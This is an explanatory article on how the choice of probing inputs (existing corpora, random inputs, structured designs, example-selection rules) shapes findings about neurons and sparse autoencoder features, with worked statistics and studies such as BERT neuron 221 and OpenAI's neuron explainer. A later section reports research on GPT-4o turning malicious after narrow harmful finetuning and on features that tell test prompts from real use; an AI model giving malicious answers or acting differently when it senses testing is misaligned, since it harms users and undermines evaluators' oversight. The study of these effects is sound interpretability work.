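# Choosing inputs for probing neurons in a neural network: existing data, random inputs or structured designs

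## What a unit's activation statistics depend on

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple numerical components, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside them. To learn what one component does, researchers usually feed the network a series of inputs, record how strongly the component responds to each, and look for what the inputs that produce strong responses have in common. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, compare this to Hubel and Wiesel's classic neurophysiology experiments, in which an electrode recorded a nerve cell's response to one stimulus after another. The inputs can come from an existing dataset, random sampling, or a design that varies chosen factors, and the choice affects almost every number the experiment produces.

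### A fixed function and a chosen distribution

A *unit* is a component that outputs a single number, its *activation*, for each input to the network. The simplest unit is a neuron, which multiplies each number from the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and outputs 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. In image networks, a component called a channel produces a map of responses across the picture, which researchers usually pool into one number by taking the average or maximum. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines "unit" more broadly, as any function that takes the network's input and returns one number.

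So write the unit as a function $f$, which takes an input $x$ (an image, say, or a passage of text) to an activation $f(x)$. Once training ends, $f$ is fixed. The researcher chooses $P$, the *probing distribution*, from which the inputs come. An *activation statistic* summarises $f$ over inputs drawn from $P$:

- the mean activation, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)]$;
- the firing rate, $\Pr_{x\sim P}[f(x)>\tau]$, which is the share of inputs that push the activation above a threshold $\tau$;
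- the maximum of $f(x)$ over the inputs tried;
- the agreement between $f(x)$ and a concept, such as the correlation between the activation and the presence of a dog.

All of these are averages or extremes of $f$ under $P$, or combinations of such averages. None is a property of $f$ alone.

A six-image example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how $P$ affects the score of a unit's description. The images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires on the three pets. Intersection over union scores a description by dividing the number of images where the unit fires and the description applies by the number where at least one of these holds. "Pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5. If the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are removed from the dataset, "animal" also scores 1, although the unit has not changed.

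The threshold for counting a unit as "firing" can also depend on $P$. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) uses the common rule of counting only the highest 0.5% of activations on the probing dataset, the fixed collection of inputs that stands in for $P$. Changing the dataset can therefore change the threshold.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a statistic computed on a probing dataset as an estimate of its value under a distribution of inputs. For several common measures, they prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs. The proof assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from that distribution. If they come from a different distribution, a larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the statistic's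 value under that other distribution.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units respond to inputs that have no obvious connection to each other. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows a language-model neuron that fires on six unrelated word sequences. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons stores unrelated ones in the same neuron. This does little harm if the concepts seldom interfere. Probing the image-model neuron with a dataset of animal photographs would reveal its response to cats but miss its response to cars.

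Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field moved to studying the features of *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given input, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature and also counts as a unit. Most of these features fire rarely. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a mean firing rate of 0.44% for features that reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start, and 0.18% for those that do not.

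Researchers now disagree about how much neurons mix concepts. Cammarata thinks the famous examples were misread, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that what a neuron adds to a model's output combined two unrelated concepts in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But unrelated inputs can still lead to the same contribution. One neuron in their study adds the name John both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who probed it only with scripture would have no reason to suspect that it also responds to the password cracker.

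### Where the inputs come from

Most studies use existing data. For images, the standard example is Network Dissection, which Feucht and Bau describe. This method runs a scene classifier on a set of photographs, marks the regions where a unit's activation is in its top 1%, and compares them with the regions where a separate model detects a plane, a head or fur. For text, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ran one language model on four collections of sentences. A neuron that seemed to respond to questions about songs in one collection seemed to respond to opening dates in another.

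Random sampling needs no dataset, only a rule for generating inputs. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million images of pure noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which classified most of them as 8. The equivalent for text is a string of random tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) uses sequences of 100 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2 small, each followed by an exact copy of itself, to check a mechanism that depends on repetition. Different kinds of random input can give different results. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) examines the tendency of language models to put much of their attention on the first token. The effect persisted on sequences of random tokens, but in Mistral and LLaMA models it disappeared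 when the sequence was a single random token repeated.

In a *structured design*, the researcher plans the inputs so that chosen factors vary in a controlled way. A factorial experiment, for example, tries every combination of the factors' levels. Borji and Lin did something similar with images by blending digits with noise in set proportions, which let them control the strength of the digit. For text, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, put vocabulary tokens one at a time into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record which ones activate an SAE feature.

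### Relevance, coverage and bias

The *deployment distribution*, $Q$, is the distribution of inputs that the network receives in actual use. *Relevance to deployment* is how closely $P$ resembles $Q$. Existing data have an obvious advantage here, but they can still differ from $Q$. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, point out that test sets typically miss part of the deployment distribution, including inputs built to make the network fail. The pseudonymous forum author testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised the same worry about recent claims that neurons are easy to interpret, and asked how the methods fare on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn on the spot.

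*Coverage* is how much of the input space, a set of factors, or the unit's range of activation the chosen inputs reach. Inputs can cover one of these well and another badly. For example, filling a single template with every token in the vocabulary covers all the tokens but only one context. This may partly explain a result from Liu and colleagues, who tested descriptions of 100 features. Descriptions that started from one-template probing first scored 72.7 out of 100, while those that started from corpus examples scored 82.1. After further rounds of testing, the gap narrowed to 88.5 against 91.4.

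A large number of inputs does not guarantee coverage. When Borji and Lin gave the image classifier ResNet152 a million noise images with some added structure, it assigned none of them to 564 of its 1,000 classes. Large collections of real text have gaps too. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a model write text to fit descriptions of neurons, and some of that text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

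*Sampling bias* is defined separately for each statistic. It is the difference $T(f,P)-T(f,Q)$, where $T(f,P)$ is the statistic's value under the probing distribution $P$ and $T(f,Q)$ is its value under the distribution of interest $Q$, usually deployment. This bias is systematic, so collecting more inputs from $P$ does not change it.

### One unit, five firing rates

Take a unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that fires when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 2. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1 in the first four rows below.

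| Inputs | Share on which the unit fires |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, with $x_2=x_1$ | 15.9% |
| Independent Gaussians | 7.9% |
| Independent and uniform | 8.9% |
| $x_2=-x_1$ | 0% |
| 5 by 5 grid of the values −2 to 2 | 12% (3 of 25 points) |

How often a unit fires depends on the joint distribution of its inputs. For example, a unit might fire when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 2, where each input has mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs are Gaussian and $x_2=x_1$, the unit fires whenever $x_1$ exceeds 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. If they are independent Gaussians, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the threshold is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean and the unit fires 7.9% of the time. If they are independent and uniform, each ranges from about −1.73 to 1.73. The pairs then fill a square of area 12, and the unit fires in a corner triangle of area 1.07, or 8.9% of the square.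 If $x_2=-x_1$, the sum is always 0, so the unit never fires and looks dead.

On the grid, only (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) exceed the threshold. Three other points lie exactly on it, so a unit that fired at "2 or more" would double its rate to 24%, while its rate under the independent Gaussians would not change. Firing rates on coarse grids are sensitive to this kind of small change in the firing rule. Each input also has a variance of 2 on the grid, which is larger than in the other cases.

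For Gaussian inputs with correlation $\rho$ (above −1) there is a general formula,

$$\text{firing rate}=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $z$. A correlation of −0.5 gives 2.3% and a correlation of 0.5 gives 12.4%. Anyone who checked $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately would find the same bell curve every time, because only the way they vary together has changed.

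All five rates in the table are correct, but each applies to a different input distribution, and using one in place of another can introduce an error. For example, if the deployed inputs are independent Gaussians and the probing data have $x_2=x_1$, the firing rate has a sampling bias of 8 percentage points. Rates can also match by coincidence. The grid's 12% agrees with the rate for deployed Gaussian inputs whose correlation is about 0.45, even though the grid points are distributed very differently.

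### What the researcher wants to know

"What does this unit do?" can mean at least three separate questions, all about how the input determines the unit's activation. Finding out how the activation affects the network's output requires another kind of experiment, such as switching the unit off, which Räuker and colleagues recommend for establishing causes rather than correlations.

**What does the unit do in use?** The answer is a statistic under $Q$, so relevance matters most. If the deployed inputs are Gaussian and always have $x_2=x_1$, the firing rate is 15.9%. The unit would behave differently on inputs that never occur, but that doesn't affect the answer.

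Firing rates alone cannot determine the function $f$ that a unit computes across all inputs. If a unit fires when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 2, but every input in the data has $x_2=x_1$, then a unit that fires when $x_1$ alone exceeds 1 would leave an identical record, however large the dataset. Distinguishing the two rules requires inputs on both sides of the boundary, in places where the rules disagree, so coverage matters more than realism here. The set of inputs to consider must still be limited. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán define a neuron's *inverse set* as all valid inputs whose activation falls in a given range, and they consider an image valid if its pixel values are within bounds and it looks natural. Others might want to include noise.

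Changing one input factor while holding the others fixed shows whether that factor affects the unit's response. With $x_2$ fixed at 1, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 2 takes the unit from silent to firing. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 with $x_1$ fixed at 1 does the same, so both inputs matter. Data in which the factors vary together cannot show this. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly responds to cloudy lungs but actually responds to a particular hospital's markings. If most scans of cloudy lungs also come from that hospital, ordinary scans will support the wrong explanation.

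In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a real case of the same confusion. They picked out SAE features that activate more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which is how earlier studies had identified "reasoning features". But reasoning text is full of words like "wait", so the words and the reasoning occur together, much as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do. When the team inserted a few of each feature's associated tokens into non-reasoning text, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features activated, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining candidates, they had a language model write non-reasoning text that activated the features, and paraphrase reasoning text so that it kept its meaning but no longer activated them. None of the features they examined reliably tracked reasoning in these tests.

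## Sampling from an existing dataset

To probe a unit with existing data, a researcher chooses a corpus, runs the network on it, stores the activations and summarises them. None of these steps is difficult, but each involves choices that can change the result.

### From a corpus to a statistic

For example, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each corpus. A feature has one activation per token, so each corpus yields 320,000 activations per feature. Storing all of them for the Pythia SAE's 16,384 features would take more than five billion numbers per corpus. But only about 160 features are active on a typical token, so storing the roughly 51 million nonzero values is enough.

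To get one number per passage instead of one per token, researchers often take the maximum activation. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, did this for 10,000 prompts and kept the 20 highest for each neuron. Longer passages are more likely to include a token on which a given feature fires. If a feature fires independently on 0.44% of tokens, it will fire at least once in 13% of 32-token passages and 36% of 100-token passages. Real activations tend to cluster, which would lower both figures. Anyone who reports a firing rate should specify whether it counts tokens or passages.

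Existing data are the default because real sentences and photographs keep the correlations that the network learned from, and people can interpret the examples that activate a unit. Many datasets also come with labels, which methods such as Network Dissection need. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers doing this kind of work on image models have chosen datasets almost entirely by whether labels were available. This criterion is convenient but unrelated to the inputs a model receives in deployment.

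A statistic computed on a corpus is accurate for deployment only to the extent that the corpus resembles what users send. A developer could remove most of the mismatch by sampling its own usage logs, at least until people started using the model differently. Outside researchers rarely have such logs, so they use web text, encyclopedia articles or public collections of conversations instead.

After choosing a corpus, researchers can draw either a representative sample or a varied one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of selecting text for training an SAE. Random sampling better preserved the original distribution of activations, but selecting for diversity often gave higher autointerpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a feature predicts its activations. A similar tradeoff probably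 applies to probing. A varied sample is likely to reveal more of what a unit responds to, but the unit's firing rate on that sample no longer estimates its rate on the corpus.

### Three meanings for one neuron

The best-known warning about this method comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they examined, they listed the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most. In the Quora corpus, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about songs. In the question-answering passages, it seemed to respond to opening dates, and in the novels, its top sentences described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident description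 of the neuron, but each description would have been different.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in the top sentences of 25 randomly chosen neurons and, for comparison, in 29 random sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora.

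The 14% may understate how easily people see patterns. In another 38% of the random sets, only one of the two annotators saw a pattern, so at least one person saw a pattern in about half of the sets. A researcher working alone would have no second annotator to check their judgment against.

Much of the effect comes from the geometry of BERT's internal representations. BERT turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. A neuron here is one of those numbers, so its top sentences are the ones farthest along one axis. The four corpora occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell most of them apart. Within each region, sentences about similar things lie close together. The far end of the Quora region along some axis might therefore be a cluster of questions about songs, while the far end of the novels' region is a cluster of sentences about something else. Each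 list looks coherent because its sentences lie close together, even if the axis has little to do with their subject.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish *global* directions, along which a concept becomes more common from any starting point in the space, from *dataset-level* directions, along which this happens only in the region that one dataset occupies. To look for both, they divided the sentences into fifths by each neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. In each corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs had a steady trend, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance, but only 1.9% had one in all four corpora. This is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some global directions exist, but most of the trends in any one corpus did not hold across the others.

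In the same study, random directions through the neurons' space, which are not units of the network, produced patterns in 82% of their sets of top sentences. A readable list of top sentences is therefore no evidence that the network uses that direction. The study is also limited as evidence about units in general, because its neurons came from BERT's final-layer vector for a special marker at the start of each sentence, which researchers often use as a summary of the whole sentence. SAE features and the neurons inside a layer respond token by token, and may behave differently. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at two earlier layers only informally, though they believe the effect occurs there too.

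### One image classifier, two photo collections

Ramaswamy and colleagues found something similar in an image model. They applied Network Dissection twice to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets produced a label for 123 neurons, and about half of these received very different labels from the two datasets (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the supplement). Neuron 239, for example, was a "pool table" neuron with ADE20k and a "horse" neuron with Pascal. Other differences were trivial, such as "plant" versus "potted plant".

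Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that neurons with several meanings were not the main cause of the differing labels. If a neuron responded to several concepts, each dataset could reveal a different one, so they checked whether each neuron's intersection over union exceeded 0.04, the usual minimum, for both of its labels. Only 7 of the 69 neurons passed.

This check is weaker than it looks, because intersection over union depends on how common a concept is. Suppose a share $p$ of images contain a dog, and a unit fires on a share $r$ of those and a share $q$ of the rest. Then

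$$\text{IoU}=\frac{pr}{p+(1-p)q}.$$

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. A neuron that fires on 80% of images with dogs and 2% of those without would have an intersection-over-union score of 0.70 on Pascal and 0.16 on ADE20k, although it responds to dogs in the same way on both. Network Dissection compares regions of images instead of whole images, but the same problem arises. A neuron could respond to both horses and pool tables and still score too low to count as a detector for one of them, if that object is rare in the images used for scoring.

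The team also tried a method that represents a concept, such as "rock", as the direction in the network's activations that best separates images containing it from images that do not. They found vectors for 32 concepts with each dataset, and these classified images well, with a mean AUC of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. (AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it.) But the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.078 in the main text and 0.087 in the accompanying table (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Some of this difference could be noise, since many directions can separate the same images about equally well. Comparing vectors trained on two halves of one dataset would show how much of the difference comes from the datasets.

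The photographs also differ in ways that labels do not capture. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's tend to show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained only the classifier's last layer on each probing dataset, with the original classifier's predictions as the target. The retrained classifier matched those predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k is the closer match, though an imperfect one.

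Matching the probing data to the training data makes sense when studying what the network learned, but matching it to the deployment data is better for studying what a unit does in use. The same retraining test would also work for comparing probing data with deployment data.

### Changing the corpus, or only the draw

Researchers often use autointerpretability scores to decide which SAE features, or which kinds of SAE, are easiest to understand. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much these scores depend on the data. In their setup, one language model reads ten passages that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common. A second model then tests the description in one of four ways:

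- **Simulation:** it predicts how strongly the feature activates.
- **Detection:** it picks out the passages that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** it judges whether the highlighted tokens fit the description.
- **Purity:** it rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, to see whether the strongest activations are specific to that concept.

The team repeated this for the same features on four corpora: the Pile, a mixed collection on which both SAEs had been trained; C4, which contains cleaned web pages; Wikipedia; and code from GitHub. In a separate experiment, they kept the corpus fixed and made five random draws for each feature, each of ten passages from the 100 that activated it most.

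They summarised the results with the *intraclass correlation*,

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score from one condition to another. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score. A value near 0 means that a feature's score on one corpus or draw tells us almost nothing about its score on the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues count anything under 0.5 as poor.

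| Score | Four corpora, Pythia | Four corpora, Apertus | Five draws, Pythia | Five draws, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Purity | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

Every value is poor. But when the descriptions were reworded and the test passages stayed the same, the intraclass correlation for simulation was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. The wording of the descriptions therefore does not explain the poor values, at least for that score.

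The feature rankings were also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best-scoring features on the Pile with the ten best on C4, and on both models the overlap was 0.68 times what chance would give. That is hard to distinguish from chance because so little overlap was expected. Pythia had 190 features that activated in all four corpora, and two random lists of ten from these would share about half a feature on average. But if the lists had shared five features, the ratio would have been about 12. When only the draw changed, the overlap for simulation, detection and purity was again near or below chance.

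Scores can be reliable even when agreement between corpora is low. A feature for Python syntax, for example, should look different on Wikipedia, where it has little to respond to. Van der Ben and colleagues accept that some features are specific to one domain, but argue that this cannot explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, because both are general web text. However, the Pile also contains code, books and academic writing, while C4 contains only web pages, so some features could reasonably behave differently on the two.

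The five draws are stronger evidence because they all came from the same corpus. If scores vary this much within one domain, a difference between two corpora is not enough to show that a feature is domain-specific. Drawing several samples from each corpus would help to distinguish domain effects from sampling variation. A feature is plausibly domain-specific if its scores differ more between corpora than between draws from the same corpus.

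However, the mean simulation score varied much more across the five draws than chance would explain. Van der Ben and colleagues describe mean scores as stable across most conditions, which is roughly true for the four corpora, where Pythia's mean ranged from 0.57 on code to 0.71 on the Pile. Across the five draws, the same mean ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Each mean covers more than 200 features, so luck in picking passages for individual features should move it by only about 0.02. Something that all the features in a draw had in common must have shifted their scores together. Such a shift would lower the intraclass correlation even if the features had kept their order, but it would not affect the overlap between top-ten lists, which was also near chance.

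One feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across five draws, even though the draws led to almost identical descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore attribute the variation to the passages they used to test the descriptions.

These results matter for comparing SAEs because the choice of SAE architecture explained at most 15% of the variance in any score (11% according to the main text), and usually almost none. The corpus also determines which features a researcher can study. Of the Pythia features in the experiment, 258 activated at least once on the Pile, but only 215 on Wikipedia.

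### What an average can hide

One response to the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found is to use a corpus that mixes many kinds of text. Neo and colleagues argue that this helped them avoid the problem when they used prompts from the Pile to study neurons that promote one particular next word, such as "as" or "only". Each of their 50 sets of top prompts drew on at least two of the smaller collections that make up the Pile, and most drew on four or more. A pattern that holds across several sources is more convincing than one that holds only on Quora. Neo and colleagues concede that a neuron whose strongest activations all occur in one kind of text could still mislead them.

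Mixing has a cost, because any average over a mixed corpus depends on the proportions of the mixture. Suppose a corpus is 80% web pages and 20% chat, and polite language is equally common in both. In web pages, politeness raises a unit's mean activation by 0.5. In chat, it lowers the mean by 1. Over the whole corpus, the average effect is

$$0.8\times 0.5+0.2\times(-1)=0.2.$$

A researcher would conclude that politeness slightly activates the unit, which understates the effect in web pages and gets its direction wrong in chat. If web pages make up a share $w$ of the corpus, the average effect is $1.5w-1$, which is positive when $w$ is above two thirds and negative when it is below. If politeness were more common in chat than in web pages, the comparison would also reflect any other differences between the two kinds of text.

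An average over a dataset can hide differences between examples, including in experiments that intervene on a unit to see how the model's output changes. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE feature that seemed important, on average across all the test sentences, for a task in which a model reads a sentence with two names and has to supply the right one at the end. But the activations showed that the feature was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. It also describes experiments that tried to steer a model's answers by adding a vector to its activations. The average effect grew smoothly as the vector got stronger, although the vector pushed the answers the wrong way for a substantial share of the examples.

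The piece recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. High variance would at least raise suspicion, though it can have many causes. Where inputs are labeled by source or type, reporting the statistic separately for each group is more informative. It's best to choose the groups in advance, since anyone who tries enough ways of dividing a dataset will eventually find one that seems to matter.

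### Pretraining text and what users send

Real language models have a problem similar to the one in the web-pages-and-chat example. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. People mostly use the assistant, but researchers often study its units on documents.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why GPT-4o starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after being trained on narrowly harmful material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They trained an SAE on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and applied it to the assistant. To find relevant features, they ranked all 2.1 million by how much their average activation on 44 test questions rose after the harmful training. For the most important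 features, they then read the top-activating examples from public datasets of both web documents (WebText) and chatbot conversations (LMSYS-Chat-1M).

Three of the features related to sarcasm. On web documents, one responded most to long passages of sarcastic bad advice, another to sarcasm in reported speech, and the third to sarcastic lines from fictional characters. In the chat data, all three responded most to an instruction to behave as a sarcastic assistant.

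Unlike the meanings of neuron 221, these findings are consistent with each other, and Wang and colleagues describe all three as "sarcastic persona" features. But each dataset alone would have shown only part of this. A researcher who saw only web documents might have labelled the third feature "sarcasm in fiction" and had little reason to expect it to matter in an assistant, while the chats alone might have suggested that the three features were duplicates.

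The choice of data for finding the features mattered less. When the team ranked features by their activations on the harmful training data instead of the 44 test questions, the three sarcasm features and a "toxic persona" feature were still among the top 100. However, 100 features take longer to examine than the ten the team ended up with.

The corpus an SAE is trained on also affects which features it has, so probing it on realistic conversations will not reveal a feature for a behaviour if it never learned one. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the same small chat model, one trained on the Pile and the other on chat data. It tests whether each can break down the model's "refusal direction", an activation direction associated with declining requests, into a few understandable features. The SAE trained on the Pile failed to do this, and its most relevant feature was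 coarse and steered the model less well than the refusal direction itself. The SAE trained on chat data did better.

Sometimes a finding carries over from one dataset to another. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to activate when the model was about to produce a made-up number or date. The researchers based this label on a dataset of answers drawn from retrieved documents. On 10,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the strongest activations fitted the same description, even in medical dialogues and German text about telecoms. This result contrasts with neuron 221, but it concerns a single feature, and the researchers already had the label in mind when they examined the new examples.

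A dataset of prompts may also be unrealistic, because test prompts can look different from real requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) looked for SAE features in a small Gemma model that distinguish test-like prompts from deployment-like ones. Most of the features that differed strongly between the two responded to formatting, such as the layout of a question-and-answer exercise, rather than to anything about being tested. A researcher who probes a model with benchmark questions may therefore find units that respond to the benchmark's layout and are seldom active in ordinary use.

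Public chat logs are only a rough substitute for deployment data, and they go out of date. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M date from 2023, but models now also work as agents, producing long transcripts full of tool calls, error messages and file contents. A firing rate measured on LMSYS-Chat-1M could be badly wrong for an agent, because a feature that hardly ever fires in that dataset might fire constantly while the agent works.

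## Selecting which recorded examples to examine

Interpreting a feature usually involves examining only a small part of its activation record. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, each feature had 320,000 recorded activations per corpus, but the language model that described the feature received only ten passages. Choosing those passages is a second sampling step, separate from choosing the corpus. Drawing new passages under the same rule changed which features looked interpretable, while changing the rule has more predictable effects.

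### Four rules applied to one unit

Suppose a researcher runs 100,000 passages through a network and records one unit's highest activation in each. The unit outputs zero on 98% of them. On the other 2,000 it responds to different material at different strengths:

| Activation | Passages | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 80 | Bread recipes |
| 2 to 6 | 420 | Other baking |
| Above 0, up to 2 | 1,500 | Kilns and furnaces |
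| 0 | 98,000 | Text of all kinds |

The researcher has time to read 20 passages. The usual rule is to choose the top-activating examples, in this case the 20 passages with the highest activations. All of them are bread recipes. "Bread recipes" reasonably describes these 20, but 96% of the passages on which the unit fires are about something else.

Uniform random selection gives an unbiased sample of the corpus, but the 20 passages it produces will probably reveal nothing about the unit, because the chance that the unit is inactive on all of them is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. Drawing only from the 2,000 passages that activate the unit solves that problem, but a typical set then contains 15 passages about kilns and furnaces, four about other baking and one bread recipe, so the researcher might conclude that the unit responds to industrial heat.

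To take equal shares from each activation quantile, the researcher sorts the active passages by activation, divides them into ten groups of 200 and draws two from each group. If the groups covered the whole corpus, nine of the ten would contain only passages with zero activation. The average mix is the same as in random selection from the active passages, because the groups are equal in size. However, the mix varies less from sample to sample, and the chance of seeing at least one bread recipe rises from 56% to 64%.

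The researcher can instead space examples evenly by activation value, dividing the range from 0 to 10 into five equal bands and drawing four passages from each, however many it contains. This gives the clearest picture of how the content changes with the strength of the response. It also exaggerates how common strong responses are, since bread recipes make up 40% of the sample but only 4% of the active passages. A single extreme value can spoil the method. If one passage had an activation of 40, each band would be 8 wide, and nearly every active passage would fall into the lowest one.

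The average number of passages of each kind in a set of 20 is:

| Rule | Silent | Kilns and furnaces | Other baking | Bread recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Random, whole corpus | 19.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Random, active only | 0 | 15 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Equal shares from each quantile | 0 | 15 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Evenly spaced in activation | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Only the random draw from the whole corpus includes passages on which the unit is silent. A researcher using any of the other rules has to add these passages separately to find out whether the unit ignores some bread recipes.

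### OpenAI's neuron explainer

A project can choose examples by one rule for writing descriptions and by another for testing them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this at OpenAI for all 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron activated most strongly, along with the neuron's activation on each token. Negative activations were set to zero and the rest were rounded to a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron, then used only that description to predict the activation on every token of other excerpts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that the team used the most strongly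 activating examples for the descriptions because they worked better than random ones.

The team used two sets for scoring: "random-only", with five random excerpts, and "top-and-random", with five of the strongest excerpts plus five random ones. Random excerpts match the model's training text, but five are too few for a unit that rarely fires. The invented unit above would not activate on any of the five about 90% of the time, and a correlation is undefined when the true activations don't vary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses top-and-random scoring for this reason. It says random fragments are preferable if the sample is large enough, but its sample was only 640 tokens per feature.

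Different descriptions also score well on the two sets. According to *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), top-and-random scoring penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so it tends to accept descriptions that are too broad. A broad description correctly predicts strong activations on the five top excerpts, and the five random excerpts seldom include text where it wrongly predicts a strong activation. The OpenAI team's contribution statement credits Leo Gao with first noticing that its explanations were overly broad.

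Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores as generally quite low. They call the top-and-random scores "more encouraging", though these averaged only 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. It interpreted such a score as meaning that the description accounted for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, which is a narrower claim than explaining all of the neuron's behaviour.

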